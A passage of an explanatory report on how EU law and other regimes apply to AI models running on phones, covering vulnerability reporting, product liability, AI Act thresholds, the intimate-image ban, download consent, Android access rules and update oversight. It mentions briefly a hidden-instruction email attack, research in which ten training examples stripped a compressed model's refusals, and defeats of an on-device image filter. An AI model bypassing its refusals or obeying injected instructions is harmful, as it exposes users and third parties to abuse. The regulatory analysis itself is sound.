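The word "susceptibility" makes it harder for a manufacturer to argue that hidden instructions exploit a limitation of all language models rather than a flaw in its own product. But manufacturers have to report a vulnerability only if there is reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited it without the system owner's permission, so a researcher who demonstrates the email attack on her own phone wouldn't trigger the duty.

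A wrong dose in the summary falls under separate rules on product liability. A new EU directive treats software as a product, and member states must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by the dose could claim compensation from the phone maker, and possibly from the laboratory, by proving that the model was defective and caused the harm. A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to supply an update needed to keep a product safe.

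### The model's provider and the adapter's developer

The AI Act separately requires providers of general-purpose models to document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of most open-source models are exempt from the first two duties.

Under European Commission guidelines published in July 2025, a model that generates text normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations. A common estimate of a model's training calculations is six times its number of parameters times its number of training tokens. A 3-billion-parameter model would reach the threshold at about 5.6 trillion tokens, so a model small enough to run on a phone can qualify.

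A company that modifies such a model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Training the adapter on 10 million tokens takes roughly 1.8 × 10¹⁷ calculations. Reaching a third would take about 185,000 times as many, even if the original model barely met the compute threshold for such models. The developer therefore doesn't become a model provider, and neither would a phone maker that only rounded the weights.

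The threshold is based on the computing power used to modify a model, which can be a poor guide to how much the model's behavior changes. Chen and colleagues needed only ten training examples to make a compressed model comply with most harmful requests. Someone could therefore remove a model's refusals without becoming its provider under these guidelines.

The developer still has duties as the app's provider, which depend on the app's purpose. An app that ranked job applicants would face much stricter rules than one that drafts letters. The AI Act's duties to report serious incidents cover high-risk systems and the most powerful models, so they wouldn't normally apply to the letter-writing app.

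### The ban on AI-made intimate images

On 2 December 2026 the AI Act began banning systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the wording, which covers selling such a system, putting it into service and using it. The quoted wording makes no exception for systems that run on a phone.

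A phone maker that includes an image generator must build in adequate safeguards. TechCentral.ie's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. An online service can look for abuse across many requests, but a local generator has to check each picture on the device. The software also can't determine whether the person in a photo has consented, so a cautious manufacturer would probably block all nudifying edits of real people. Breaking the EU ban can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

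Open-source systems aren't exempt from the ban, but the AI Act distinguishes a model from a complete system. The ban is therefore harder to apply to someone who publishes only a weights file than to a developer who puts the weights in a "nudify" app. The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties of AI users. This exemption may cover someone who runs a generator at home, although criminal law can still apply to the images.

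Enforcement has started with the large distributors. On the first day of the ban, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they were preventing the spread of these apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). App stores can remove apps but not weights that people download from elsewhere. The Commission is accepting comments on its draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

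A grace period ended the same day for generative AI systems that were on the EU market before 2 August 2026. Their providers must now mark output as AI-generated in a form that software can read. A local image generator has to add this mark on the device, because the image may never pass through the provider's servers.

### Consent for a background download

A phone maker may need users' consent to send a model to phones they have already bought. Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, the rule behind cookie banners, requires consent before a company stores information on a user's device or reads information from it. The rule isn't limited to personal data, so it can cover model weights.

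Storage does not require consent if it is strictly necessary to provide an online service the user has explicitly requested. Someone who taps "summarise" and learns that the feature needs a download has clearly made such a request. In Hanff's test, Chrome downloaded the model although nobody had asked for an AI feature.

Google's best argument for an exemption is that people who choose a browser also expect it to protect them from scams. In 2012, the EU's data protection authorities accepted the exemption for cookies that protect a service the user has requested, but not for those that protect other services. Scam detection seems to fit the accepted category if it is part of the browser. But the storage must also be strictly necessary, and Chrome can display web pages without the model, so the exemption is doubtful for the first download.

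The case for installing repairs without asking again is stronger, because a user who has accepted a model presumably wants it to be safe. In 2021, EU governments supported an exemption for security updates, provided users were told about each one and could postpone it or turn off automatic installation. The exemption was part of a proposed regulation that the Commission abandoned in 2025. The CRA will require automatic security updates in many cases, but it doesn't amend Article 5(3).

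### How much control Google keeps over access

If the model in the example is Gemini Nano, EU competition law also limits Google's power to decide which apps may use it. On 16 July 2026, the European Commission ended six months of proceedings under the Digital Markets Act with a binding decision on 11 Android features. According to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page, rival AI services must get free access as effective as Google's own, including on other manufacturers' phones. Google must comply by the release of Android 18, or by 1 August 2027 at the latest.

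Bruegel (2026), an economic policy think tank, supports such rules because most people carry only one phone, so companies can't easily reach them any other way. Apple (2026) objected to the draft measures and called it a legal error to require access for uses that the platform owner doesn't pursue with its own services.

The Hacker News' *E.U. Orders Google to Open Android Mic, Camera and Screen* (2026) reports that Google can't require certification for apps that call Android's own models, install their own shared models or run in the background. Google also can't restrict these functions by type of app or purpose. It must give other apps the same background access as its own, so AICore's rule that an app must be open on the screen may have to change.

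Google may still take security measures that are strictly necessary, backed by evidence and no stricter for other companies than for itself. A content filter that also covered Google's own services would therefore be easier to defend than one that covered only its rivals.

Google may require assistants to be certified for five more sensitive features, including AppFunctions and screen automation. An assistant might have to show that it confirms risky actions with the user and resists attacks such as hidden instructions. Google and independent bodies will assess applications within four weeks. But users must be able to allow an uncertified assistant to use these features on their own device. Google can suspend a certified assistant only if it has consistent evidence of practices that can cause severe and immediate harm.

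Critics disagree about whether Google has lost too much control or kept too much. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, said the decision gave outside apps powerful permissions and removed the vetting that phone makers do today. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) objects that Google will help decide whether its competitors qualify, using vague criteria such as being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". The April draft had no certification scheme. Walker's objection is stronger for functions outside the scheme, which include continuous access to the microphone, camera and screen with the user's consent.

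Google announced on 29 September that it had appealed. Google asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision and grant temporary relief, according to Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026). The decision remains binding unless a court suspends or annuls it.

### Medical devices and vehicles

The CRA doesn't require manufacturers to get approval for each new model version. Medical device and vehicle regulators have stricter systems, which show how governments could supervise updates.

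The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes its intended changes, explains how it will test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. It can then release changes that follow the plan without submitting a new application. UN Regulation 156, which the EU and many other countries apply to vehicles, first requires the manufacturer to have a process for managing updates.

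| | FDA plan | UN Regulation 156 |
|---|---|---|
| What authorities approve in advance | Particular changes and the method for testing them | The manufacturer's update process, for up to three years, and the type of vehicle |
| What the manufacturer tests | Whether each change meets the limits in the plan | Whether the update fits each vehicle version and affects safety or an approved system |
| What the manufacturer records | The change, the test results and the new version | The purpose, the vehicles affected, the software versions and the checks |
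| When it needs further approval | A significant change falls outside the plan | The update affects an approved system |

In February 2020, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound pictures of the heart. The manufacturer's submission included an early example of a plan for future changes to the software. In a study before the authorisation, eight nurses without ultrasound expertise used the software, and cardiologists judged their pictures.

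Mercedes-Benz had to get further approval for a faster version of Drive Pilot, a system that takes over the driving on some motorways. In December 2024 Germany's vehicle authority approved raising its maximum speed from 60 to 95 km/h. Mercedes then offered the update free to owners whose cars already had the system. Under Regulation 156, a car must also be able to return to the previous software, or to a safe state, if an update fails. The manufacturer has to tell the owner what an update changes, which Microsoft usually doesn't do in its notices for Phi Silica.

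A system model fits poorly with the FDA's approach. Suppose the app developer starts selling software that uses the phone's built-in model to detect a disease. A change control plan covers changes that the developer controls, but the phone maker could replace the model at any time. The developer would have to either test each new version before patients received it and keep the app from running on untested versions, or include a fixed model in the app.

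### Laws that would block content on the device

Some lawmakers want phones themselves to block certain content. In 2021 Utah passed a law requiring new phones and tablets to have a pornography filter switched on by default, but the law would take effect only after five other states passed similar laws.

In December 2025, the British government said that it wanted to make it impossible for children in the UK to take, share or view nude images, and that it planned to work with technology companies on nudity detection. Members of the House of Lords also proposed requiring phones and tablets to have "tamper-proof" software that prevents people from recording, sending or viewing child sexual abuse material. These proposals would turn optional protections, such as Android's nudity warnings, into a duty for manufacturers.

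Supporters argue that blocking a picture on the phone can protect a child before anyone else sees it. This also works with encrypted messages, and the phone doesn't have to report anyone, which avoids one of the main objections to Apple's 2021 scanning plan. If someone is pressuring a child to send a picture, the child may need a block that neither of them can switch off.

Critics reply that adults might have to prove their age to remove the block, and that a government could later extend the block to other content. The classifier will also make mistakes, for example with medical photographs or family pictures.

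"Tamper-proof" is also a very demanding standard, because researchers have shown how to defeat SafetyCore's image model. An owner who can install another operating system can remove the filter, so a strict version of the rule might require manufacturers to prevent owners from installing one.
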